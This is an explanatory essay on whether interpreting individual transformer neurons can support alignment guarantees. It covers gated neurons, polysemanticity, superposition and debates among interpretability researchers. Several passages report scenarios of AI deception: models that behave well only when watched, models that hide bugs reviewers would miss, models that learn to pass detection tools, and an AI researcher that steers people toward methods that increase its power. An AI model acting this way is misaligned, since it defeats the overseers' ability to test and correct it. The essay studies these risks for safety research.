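# Whether interpreting individual neurons can give the low-level understanding that alignment needs

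## Neurons, features and the question

Neuron-level interpretability tries to explain an artificial neural network by working out what its individual neurons respond to and what effects they have. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network alongside its visible behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Tests also cover only a finite set of inputs. Some researchers conclude that nobody can be confident in a system without knowing what its smallest working parts do, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. Others reply that networks spread each concept over many neurons, so reading neurons one at a time cannot supply that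 knowledge.

### Where the neurons are

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the sequence through a stack of layers. At each token position the transformer holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream. A lookup table of embeddings supplies the starting list for each token. Each layer then makes two additions to the list, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer a final matrix converts the list into next-token scores. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

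h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and each remaining term is whatever that block added.

A neuron is one hidden unit inside an MLP, though the word is also used more loosely. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, apply it to any coordinate of a network's internal representation, and in image models it often means a whole filter that sweeps across the picture. The narrower sense is used because a nonlinear function inside the MLP acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the individual units matter to the computation. Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its coordinates together, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single MLP unit is therefore at least a plausible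 candidate for a meaningful part, while a single entry of the residual stream is a poor one.

The sum also shows how much of a transformer lies outside its neurons. The embeddings, the attention blocks and the final matrix contain no MLP neurons. An MLP processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. A neuron can respond to "bank" in the sense of a river bank only if attention has already brought in information from the surrounding words. Many large open models also have a router that chooses which of several MLPs ("experts") to run on each token. So even a complete and correct list of what every neuron means would leave part of the model unexplained.

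### The gated neuron and its two poles

In the simplest networks, as Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation*, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Most current language models use a gated design instead. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with one version of it, SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and so takes two readings of the residual stream x:

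g_i = w_gate,i · x  and  u_i = w_up,i · x

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the products. The activation of neuron i is then

a_i = σ(g_i) · u_i

In SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, slightly below zero when z is moderately negative, and close to zero when z is very negative. The neuron has a third list of weights, w_out,i, and adds the vector a_i · w_out,i to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these vectors over all the neurons in the layer.

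This toy example is adapted from Gerstner and Schütze (2025), *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose the residual stream has only three entries. The first is high when a verb should come next, the second is high when "review" is a likely next word, and the third concerns something else. (Real residual streams have thousands of entries, and concepts rarely line up with single ones.) Let w_gate = (1, 0, 0), w_up = (0, 1, 0) and w_out = (0, 0.5, 0). For x = (2, 1, −1), the gate reading is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76, and the up reading is 1. The activation is 1.76 × 1 = 1.76. The neuron adds 1.76 × (0, 0.5, 0) = (0, 0.88, 0), and the residual stream becomes (2, 1.88, −1). A verb and "review" were both already likely, and the neuron has made "review" more likely. Varying the signs of the two readings gives four cases.

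| Residual stream x | g | σ(g) | u | Activation a | Change to the "review" entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | +0.88 |
| (2, −1, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | −0.88 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | −1 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 | +0.13 |

In the second row the neuron is just as active as in the first, but it subtracts its output vector. Different kinds of text can thus make one neuron have opposite effects, so it makes sense to count each sign of the activation as a separate pole with a possible meaning of its own. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a geometric reason for this. When an activation is large, σ(g) is nearly equal to g, and the neuron behaves almost like the plain product g · u. This product is strongly positive only when the input lies along the sum of the two reading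 vectors, and strongly negative only when it lies along their difference. The two directions are close to perpendicular in the models they examined, so there is little reason to expect the poles of one neuron to have related meanings. In a single MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, they count 20,480 poles, two for each of 10,240 neurons.

Two poles are still a simplification, since the table has four rows. In *GLUScope* (2026), Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and sorted the neuron's activations by the signs of g and u. In 67.7% of cases g was positive and u negative, and the strongest examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later". They found no pattern where both were positive. The clear pattern appeared in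 the 17.34% of cases where both were negative, when "again" was often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, for instance after "once". The activation is positive whenever g and u have the same sign, so these last two combinations belong to the same pole. Because Swish never falls much below zero, activations with a negative g tend to be weak, and a list of the pole's strongest examples would have missed the clear pattern entirely.

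### What an interpretation contains

Gerstner and Schütze sort existing work by whether it examines a neuron's inputs or its outputs. In input-centred studies, researchers try to find what makes a neuron activate. Usually they run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages with the highest activations and look for what those passages share. The approach is older than language models. Feucht and Bau trace one form of it to 2009, when Dumitru Erhan searched for the images that most strongly activated a neuron in an image network. With handwritten digits, neurons in early layers responded most to lines and curves, and those in later layers to whole digits.

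Output-centred studies examine what a neuron causes. Researchers inspect its output weights to see which next words it makes more or less likely, or they ablate it, fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and measure what changes. A smaller body of work relates what a neuron responds to with what it outputs, for instance by checking whether it adds more of the direction it responds to or removes it. Some methods need no text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), for example, use only the weights, which they project onto the model's vocabulary.

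The "again" neuron is a good reason to want an account of both what activates a neuron and what its activation does. Its output weights suggest that it predicts "again", but its input weights point in the opposite direction, and neither set shows when it will be active. Likewise, a description of the text that triggers a neuron can be accurate without showing whether the rest of the model uses the activation.

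Such descriptions refer to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, either along one neuron or along a direction across many. Definitions differ on how far a feature must make sense to people. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept that humans can interpret and require that changing the feature change the related behaviour. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, and they allow for features with no human name. This difference matters when a search for a neuron's meaning fails, because if some features have no human description, a neuron that looks meaningless might still have one precise role.

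A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated, such as cats and cars in one well-known image model. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a very small language model, Gemma 3 270M. Neuron 331 in layer 16 responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. Neuron 543 in the same layer responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its automated interpretability score was 0.93, the highest of the three neurons shown. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts that most activate a polysemantic neuron into groups by concept and looks for one explanation per group. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, so a moderate value can mean something different from a high one. Both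 methods still interpret individual neurons, but give each a longer description.

The leading hypothesis for why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If so, the features lie in combinations of neurons, and researchers try to recover them by adding one of two kinds of network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the list from those features. A transcoder also has a large dictionary with few features active at a time, but it imitates the MLP's computation by learning to produce the MLP's output from its input. Both are approximations, and whatever they fail to reproduce remains as an uninterpreted error term. Studying neurons directly introduces no such error term, because neurons are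 parts of the model itself.

A circuit is a set of units together with their connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The units can be neurons, learned features or whole attention blocks. The claim needs a test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model really performs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a common measure. They choose a score m, for example how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ablate everything outside the circuit by setting it to its average value, and compute

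faithfulness = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the score drops to 0.4, the result is 0.1, where 0 would mean that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. The top and bottom of each fraction are averages over a set of sentences, so a circuit that overshoots on some and undershoots on others can still score near 1. The measure also covers only the outputs on those sentences. It is evidence about the computation, but it can be high for a circuit that fails on other kinds of sentences.

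### Three questions

Arguments about neurons and alignment often run together three things that need separate evidence.

The most modest question is whether a short description of a single neuron can predict when it activates, with which sign, and what changes when someone alters it. For the "again" neuron, such a description predicts only part of its behaviour.

Descriptions of individual neurons may not add up to an account of the model. Bereska and Gavves remark that if every neuron had exactly one meaning, fully interpreting a model would be as tractable as characterising all its neurons and their connections. Even in that best case, the connections would need characterising too, and the remark leaves out attention. The "again" neuron shows the difficulty on a small scale. Gerstner and Schütze note that, in the cases where its role is clear, "again" already ranks high among the candidate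 next words before the neuron adds to it. Something elsewhere in the model raised the word first, and the neuron's description does not identify it. Some behaviours do seem to depend on small groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, it reports groups of at most 128 neurons that pass tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The method found no passing group for the remaining prompts, which might mean that no such group exists or that the search missed it. Even a group that passes explains only one layer's part in the behaviour.

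The last question is whether such an account would support a guarantee, meaning a justified claim about a model's behaviour on all inputs of a stated kind, including untested ones. Barez and colleagues count such guarantees, along with proof that a model lacks some capability, among the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed. They also describe a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and obtaining reliable control or a safety guarantee. The gap exists partly because a guarantee must rule out exceptions, while descriptions of neurons generalise from examples, which in GLUScope are the sixteen strongest for each type of activation. Guaranteeing that OLMo-7B never produces "again" in some class of contexts would require a bound on how much this neuron and every other component can add to that word's score, over every text in the class. Such a bound could in principle be calculated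 from the weights, without a verbal description of any neuron.

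## The argument that alignment guarantees need neuron-level explanation

The usual case for interpretability is modest. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) presents the simple idea that people who understand how a model makes its decisions can better assess whether it is behaving safely. An argument for guarantees has to establish much more, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Tests cover only a finite set of inputs.
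2. A capable model may behave differently on inputs that nobody tested.
3. A guarantee must therefore rest on the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
4. A harmful mechanism may be small, so an account of the mechanism must not leave anything out.
5. Neurons and weights are the model's real parts. Any substitute unit brings approximation error, and something harmful could hide in the error.
6. A guarantee therefore needs a complete explanation at the level of neurons.

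Researchers who accept the argument's early steps often reject the later ones. Chris Olah and Jan Leike come close to making the whole argument in places, but neither thinks the explanation has to be in terms of individual neurons.

### What tests can establish

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) starts from the size of the input space, which grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible twenty-token prompts, and a billion tests would cover one in 10^91 of them. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but Olah argues that realistic inputs also vary in too many ways for it to help to study the model only on those, an approach he once favoured. In a natural photograph, for example, any object might enter the frame from any side.

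Testing only some inputs can still support a strong statistical claim. Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A million tests without a failure therefore make a failure rate above three in a million implausible. At that rate, a model would still fail about 3,000 times in a billion prompts. The calculation assumes that inputs in real use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

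The second premise challenges that assumption. Leike, who in 2023 co-led OpenAI's team for aligning AI much smarter than people, explained the problem to Rob Wiblin of the podcast and careers organisation 80,000 Hours by comparing two imagined systems. One truly tries to do what people intend, and the other does so only while people are watching, so the two look the same under observation. Ordinary training could produce the second kind by accident. If reviewers reward code in which they see no bugs, a model might learn to avoid all bugs or only those that reviewers would find, and the training record would fit either case. Neel Nanda, who runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that models do sometimes act differently when someone is testing them. A clean test record therefore cannot rule out deception, as a guarantee must, though none of this shows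 that any particular model is deceptive.

### Strong and weak methods

Alignment researchers sometimes divide their methods into weak and strong ones. People trust a weak method because it has worked on the systems they have tried it on, but a larger model or a new architecture could unexpectedly break it. A strong method comes with an argument, ideally a proof, based on a detailed understanding of what is happening inside the system, so there is much less doubt about which other systems it will work on. Some researchers prefer the term "empirically promising" to "weak", pointing out that many practical alignment techniques have held up well as models grew.

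The third premise is, in effect, that only a strong method can support a guarantee. Leike took a similar view of the most powerful systems. In an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said that aligning a superintelligence would require much more confidence than "a bunch of empirical evaluations" can give. He hoped for formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but said that nobody yet knew what this would look like. Neither idea obviously requires explaining individual neurons.

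Olah's essay explains how understanding a mechanism could replace exhaustive testing. Programmers can understand programs with enormous input spaces because the code is a compact description of what the program does. For example, someone who reads code that adds two 64-bit numbers can see that it handles all 2^128 possible inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, if people can learn to read them. Olah compares parameters to the instructions of a compiled program and activations to the contents of its memory. Just as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, a weight means little until one knows what the activations it connects represent. He mentions two easier approaches, studying toy networks with few input dimensions and studying a real network only near one input, but neither gives the coverage that a guarantee about a large model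 needs.

The essay is about how understanding is possible, and Olah makes no claim in it about safety. Moving from understanding to a guarantee needs a separate argument, because interpretability can itself be a weak method. Labels based on the examples that activate neurons most strongly are generalisations from experience, and so is a safety claim built on thousands of them. But a bound calculated from the weights could support a guarantee even if nobody could describe the parts. The third premise is therefore convincing if it means that a proof must be about the actual weights, but much less so if it means that people must be able to say what each part does.

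### Leaving nothing out

Leike's interviews support the fourth premise most clearly. He told Filan that a good technique would work at the level of individual neurons, so that researchers don't miss anything, and also at the scale of the entire model, because everything in it is connected. He told Wiblin that researchers also need that scale because what they are looking for might be anywhere in the network. Researchers who inspect a model by hand can study neurons in detail but can't cover the whole model, so Leike wanted to automate the work. His team had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of roughly 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, and he conceded that the average explanation was not very good.

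In both interviews, however, Leike also said that neurons are probably the wrong thing to interpret, because so many are polysemantic. They were a simple example for trying out automation. He asked for fine detail and full coverage, but left open which units would provide them.

A small mechanism may not be hard to find. Leike gave Filan a rough calculation for a single neuron that represents whether a piece of code is bad, though he stressed that real models do not work this way. The number of labelled examples needed to find that neuron would be about the logarithm of the number of neurons. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, 18 or 19 examples are enough to search 300,000 neurons. But the demand for complete coverage is a response to misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, and nobody can label examples of such misbehaviour.

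Enumerative safety, or safety by enumeration, is the hope of meeting this demand by listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls the optimism that followed early results on a model with only 512 neurons, when some people hoped to solve alignment by tracing the circuits involved in moral reasoning. By 2024 or 2025, on the same account, much of the clarity had gone. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already attacked the idea. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, picked out his critique of enumerative safety for readers with very little time. The following month he debated Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo. In the transcript, Segerie and Bushnaq (2023), *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie objects that the procedure is poorly specified.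 He adds that deception might be so diffuse that no part of the model is deceptive. (He later noted that Anthropic's work on extracting features from a small model had changed his mind a little.)

Diffuse mechanisms are a serious problem because a list of parts rules out danger only if the danger would appear as an entry on it. Knowledge of chemistry, a habit of following instructions and an ability to write clearly are each harmless, but together they can produce instructions for a poison. An inspector could describe every part correctly and still miss the harm. Checking combinations by hand quickly becomes hopeless, since the 20,480 poles in one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B form about 210 million pairs, without counting larger groups or other layers. If harmful mechanisms can be spread out, "leaving nothing out" has to include how parts combine, which a longer list of parts would not show.

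### Complete does not mean neuron by neuron

The reasoning behind the fifth premise conflates two kinds of completeness. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave an unexplained remainder, and a harmful behaviour might depend on it. Studying neurons directly leaves no remainder, which seems to imply that a complete account must be an account of neurons.

Researchers already have complete knowledge of a network at the lowest level, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any activation precisely, yet they still do not understand the system. If complete information about neurons were enough, the file of weights would count as the explanation. Researchers lack a description that people can reason with, and a description of a neuron is also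 an approximation. Leike's team found a neuron that responds to text about Canada. Calling it "the Canada neuron" ignores whatever else it does, and something harmful could go unnoticed there, just as it could in what a transcoder leaves out.

A complete description also does not have to use neurons. For example, the sum s = a₁ + a₂ and the difference d = a₁ − a₂ fully describe two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, because a₁ = (s + d)/2 and a₂ = (s − d)/2. If the model represents some concept by activating both neurons equally, s is more natural to track. Neurons are still convenient coordinates for part of the calculation, because they are a privileged basis and anyone calculating what the layer does must convert back to them at the nonlinear step.

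An incomplete explanation could be enough for a guarantee. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action only when a score f(x) exceeds 10, and researchers split the score into an explained part and a remainder, f(x) = g(x) + e(x). If they prove that g(x) never exceeds 7 and e(x) never exceeds 2 on any input of the stated kind, then the score never exceeds 9 on those inputs and the model never takes the action, even if nobody knows what the remainder represents. The proof needs a limit on the worst-case error. An average error over sample texts isn't enough, because the remainder might be tiny on all of them and reach 4 on some other input. Proofs with worst-case limits exist for some small networks. An error of unknown size would ruin a guarantee, as the fifth premise states, but the premise wrongly assumes that the error of every approximation is unbounded.

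Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard for explanations than matching the model's outputs. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. This standard would catch an explanation that gets the right output through the wrong steps. But they define it over a distribution of data and ask only for a close match, so an explanation could meet the standard and still fail on a rare input.

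Olah argues that researchers must break activations into parts they can understand independently. He thinks this would be much easier if features lined up with neurons, and he sees some reason to expect that they would. Processors operate on bytes, so programmers tend to store information in bytes, and activation functions may similarly lead networks to store features in single neurons. But he grants that many neurons are polysemantic, and compares a network without readable neurons to a program with a strange memory layout, which is harder to reverse engineer but not impossible.

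Bushnaq goes further and sees no reason to treat neurons as the basic variables of the computation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial of that degree, fitted to the same text, would in effect be a lookup table and would fail on any passage it had not seen. GPT-3 works on new text, so Bushnaq infers that the algorithm inside it has a description much shorter than its list of weights. He draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the parameters compute the same function. If the settings that fit the data perfectly form a line instead of a single point, the model effectively has one fewer parameter, or two fewer if they form a plane. He hopes to find a description that is simpler than the weights but still matches the network's low-level behaviour exactly.

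This is the best statement of how an explanation could be complete without neurons, but so far it is mostly a hope. The argument supports the claim that a shorter description exists, but doesn't show that people can find it, and some of the units in that description could still be neurons. Segerie objected that a chess program may memorise endgames, for which no short description exists. Bushnaq replied that stored facts work like a database, which can be separated from the algorithm that uses it. That seems fair for most purposes, but a guarantee would have to cover the database too, since a rare trigger for harmful behaviour is the kind of thing a model might store there. Bushnaq also said he could think of only one published case of reverse engineering that was probably right, a small transformer that does modular addition.

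### Transistors and programs

A common objection to all low-level work draws an analogy with computers. Someone can know everything about transistors and still know very little about the programs that run on them, and the same programs could run on transistors of a different design. Networks seem to be similar. If researchers change the activation function or rewire small pieces, the network will usually learn to do much the same thing, provided it still trains. The details of single neurons would then have little to do with what a model does overall.

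*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful version of the argument, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. At the computational level, a cash register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, and at the implementation level, it might consist of gears or silicon. The paper argues that no level is enough alone, and cites the worm *C. elegans* as an example. Biologists mapped all of the worm's neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

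Their discussion of deception exposes a gap in the argument for neuron-level guarantees. One can ask which units take part when a model deceives someone and which algorithm they carry out, but one can also ask what counts as lying for an AI system. They report that researchers have concentrated on implementation and relatively neglected this last kind of question. A guarantee against deception has to specify what counts as deception, and even a complete list of neuron descriptions would not contain that definition.

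Defenders of low-level work can reply that networks that learn "much the same thing" after small changes may still differ on rare inputs, and that a guarantee concerns one particular trained model on all inputs of some kind. He et al. themselves hold that the other levels cannot replace the study of implementation. In Bushnaq's version of the transistor comparison, someone with a record of a laptop's transistor states should look for a mapping from those states to something like program code, rather than ask which one is the Safari transistor. The separate programs and their functions would then become visible. The transistor record remains the evidence that any such mapping has to fit.

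The most far-reaching reply is that large networks may have no reliable level of description above the low one. Engineers designed computers in layers so that programmers could ignore the hardware, but nobody designed language models that way. Some alignment researchers suspect that every description above "directions, and simple functions of directions" fails to predict some of what the model does. Others find this hard to believe, since people predict animals, companies and markets quite well without studying their smallest parts. The two sides disagree partly about what "reliable" means. The doubters call a description reliable only if it predicts all behaviour accurately, and they say that animals and markets have no such description either. Their opponents would accept less accuracy in exchange for knowing which new situations are likely to be dangerous, and they see no way to learn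 that from directions alone.

The reply has some force, because a guarantee requires explanations that are "reliable" in the demanding sense. But it does little to support explanation by individual neurons, because the level it defends consists of directions, most of which involve many neurons. People who make the reply also tend to say that piecing together an understanding from such parts is very hard. If they are right about both the need for this level and the difficulty of working from it, a guarantee based on human understanding may be impossible for large models at any level.

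### Models as complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers chose the wrong kind of science to imitate. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott count today's AI models among complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that no part has. They note that models often behave largely the same when someone removes entire layers, and they infer that researchers can learn more from how the parts are organized than from the parts in isolation.

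They also argue that a short explanation probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, but they assume that a useful explanation must be short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps under a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a summary that short captured what the model does, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Any compression will drop unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

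Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics in general without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. This is a fair answer to the claim that interpretability is impossible in principle. It works less well for a model in use, which exchanges information with people and software that nobody designed to be studied. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the interaction between an advanced AI agent and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing predicts its outcome faster than running the process itself. Coarse models might still make robust but limited predictions about new situations.

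The argument from size works only if explanations must be short, and Olah doesn't expect them to be. He thinks understanding a network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and people do eventually understand programs as large as operating systems by studying them one piece at a time. An explanation of a frontier model could run to millions of pages if its parts could be checked separately. Other AI systems would then have to write and check most of it, which raises the question of whether they can be trusted. Leike saw a risk that an AI system doing alignment research might steer people towards methods that increase its own power.

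Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. But a pattern that summarises many neurons is also a compression, so it can miss unusual cases just as a short verbal explanation can. Their point about rare cases supports the fourth premise, because it implies that a summary with gaps cannot justify a guarantee. Their case is much stronger if the aim is practical progress, since a method can be useful without a guarantee.

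### Doing without guarantees

Alignment may not need guarantees. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that developers can set safety objectives and measure directly how well a model meets them, without any mechanistic understanding. Segerie argues that other methods can probably achieve the goals of interpretability better, especially for dealing with deceptive models. Leike called interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient. He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment by studying behaviour alone, and he had no account of how fully understanding a model's internals would solve the alignment of superintelligence.

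His own plan shows how one might proceed without a guarantee at the start. Instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, he wanted to build a system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, with enough evidence of its trustworthiness to let it help align the next system, and so on. Interpretability would serve as a check. A model would fail if researchers found signs of deception inside it, while finding none with tools known to detect deception would be some evidence in its favour. To test the tools, his team planned to deliberately train deceptive models with harmless goals. He also warned developers not to train a model against the tools, because it would probably learn to pass them and make them useless. This check requires a tool that works on the deception in question, but not an account of every neuron.

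Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend heavily on adversarial testing by large teams of people and AI systems, and would rely on their findings in the near term. The case of GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, seems to him to support this approach. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts, who works in interpretability, says he still can't point to a safety success from applying it.

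But he would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Bushnaq takes the same view more sharply, and does not expect today's outside checks for deception to keep working on much smarter systems. He would rather understand the circuits well enough to know that a given kind of training could never produce a model able to evade his detector. Leike worried about an intermediate case, in which a company has a valuable model that is probably aligned, a few experts remain unconvinced, and every week of delay is expensive.

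The practical disagreement is therefore about when developers need to study mechanisms and whether they will get any warning. Developers who rely on tests now and plan to study mechanisms later are counting on noticing when the tests stop working. They could notice in the case of sycophancy because users saw the behaviour. But a model that behaves well only when observed would keep passing the tests, and developers would have no obvious sign that they needed to switch.

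## What theory says about superposition and distributed representation

A distributed representation encodes each concept as a pattern over many units rather than in a single unit. Ordinary computer memory, by contrast, stores each variable's value at a specific address. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes an extreme form of distributed representation, in which every item is spread evenly over all the components of a long vector. Any subset of the components then represents the same item as the whole vector, only less precisely. If a language model worked like that, each neuron would carry a little information about every concept, but not enough to identify any of them clearly.

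Most networks are probably less extreme. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of distributed representation to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, and note that the networks Hinton trained that year learned distributed representations in which neurons still encoded interpretable features. Theory therefore has to explain when networks spread concepts across so many neurons that individual neurons are no longer interpretable.

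### Directions, axes and sparse features

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. With two input neurons, the weights (1, 0) give the first neuron's activation alone and the weights (0.6, 0.8) give a mixture, which is no harder to compute. This step therefore works equally well for a feature that lies along any direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives one reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A later neuron can pick out such a feature in a single step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to recover.

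The nonlinearity makes the neurons a privileged basis. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Representing features along the neuron axes also has an advantage in training. If a feature has its own neuron, the neuron's threshold can remove a little noise from that feature without affecting any other. When two features share a neuron, the threshold acts on their sum, and a negative contribution from one can cancel the other. Elhage and colleagues describe this as an incentive for features to line up with neurons, but they stress that features often don't.

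Having more useful features than neurons creates the opposing pressure. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.01, so reading one feature picks up about 1% of any other active feature. This error, called interference, grows roughly with the square root of the number of active features, so 50 of them would cause an error of about 7%, and 10,000 would cause one as large as the signal. Features can therefore share neurons only if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Many features seem to be sparse. A feature for Martin Luther King, for example, would be inactive on most words in a text because they have nothing to do with him.

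### Five features in two neurons

Suppose a model represents five features as directions 72 degrees apart in the plane of two neurons. When one feature is fully active, the two neurons have the following activations.

| Active feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

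A positive reading on the first neuron could come from feature 1, 2 or 5. The size of the reading does not identify the feature, because 0.31 could be feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength, or feature 1 at about a third of its strength. An accurate description of this neuron would list three unrelated features for positive readings and two for negative ones, and a reader still could not tell which was present. If only one feature is active, the readings from both neurons together identify it. For example, (0.31, 0.95) can only be feature 2.

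The next layer can read feature 1 by taking the dot product with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for the other two. Multiplying the result by 1.45, subtracting 0.45 and applying ReLU then gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. Two neurons can therefore represent five on-off features without error, as long as no two are active together.

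If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, then when one feature is active, the probability that at least one of the other four is also active is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The resulting error depends on which features are active together. When 1 and 2 are both active, the next layer reads each of them as 1.45 and the others as 0, so it identifies the right features but overstates their values. When 1 and 3 are both active, their directions partly cancel and the sum points along feature 2. The next layer then reads feature 2 as 0.45, though it is absent, and misses both features that are present. Training that minimises average error can leave such a rare mistake in place, but a guarantee has to rule it out, because anyone who knows the weights could look for an input that causes it.

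So reading neurons one at a time can fail in principle, even when every description is correct. The example does not show that real neurons end up in this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues did train a model that produced the pentagon, but its two hidden units had no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so by their own usage those units are not neurons. Adding ReLU to them would erase negative readings, and feature 4 would disappear completely. (A gated neuron keeps its sign, so it would fare better.)

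### What small trained models do

Elhage and colleagues used artificial data so that they would know the true features in advance. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls evenly between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the model's direction for feature i. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature by its importance. The experiments varied the sparsity and importance of the features, the sizes n and m, and whether features tended to occur together.

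With 20 features and five dimensions, the model without a ReLU represented only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As features became sparser, it represented more of them by having features share dimensions, starting with the less important ones, until all of them did. With five features and two dimensions, the ReLU model represented two features when they were always active, four at 80% sparsity, and all five, arranged in a pentagon, at 90%.

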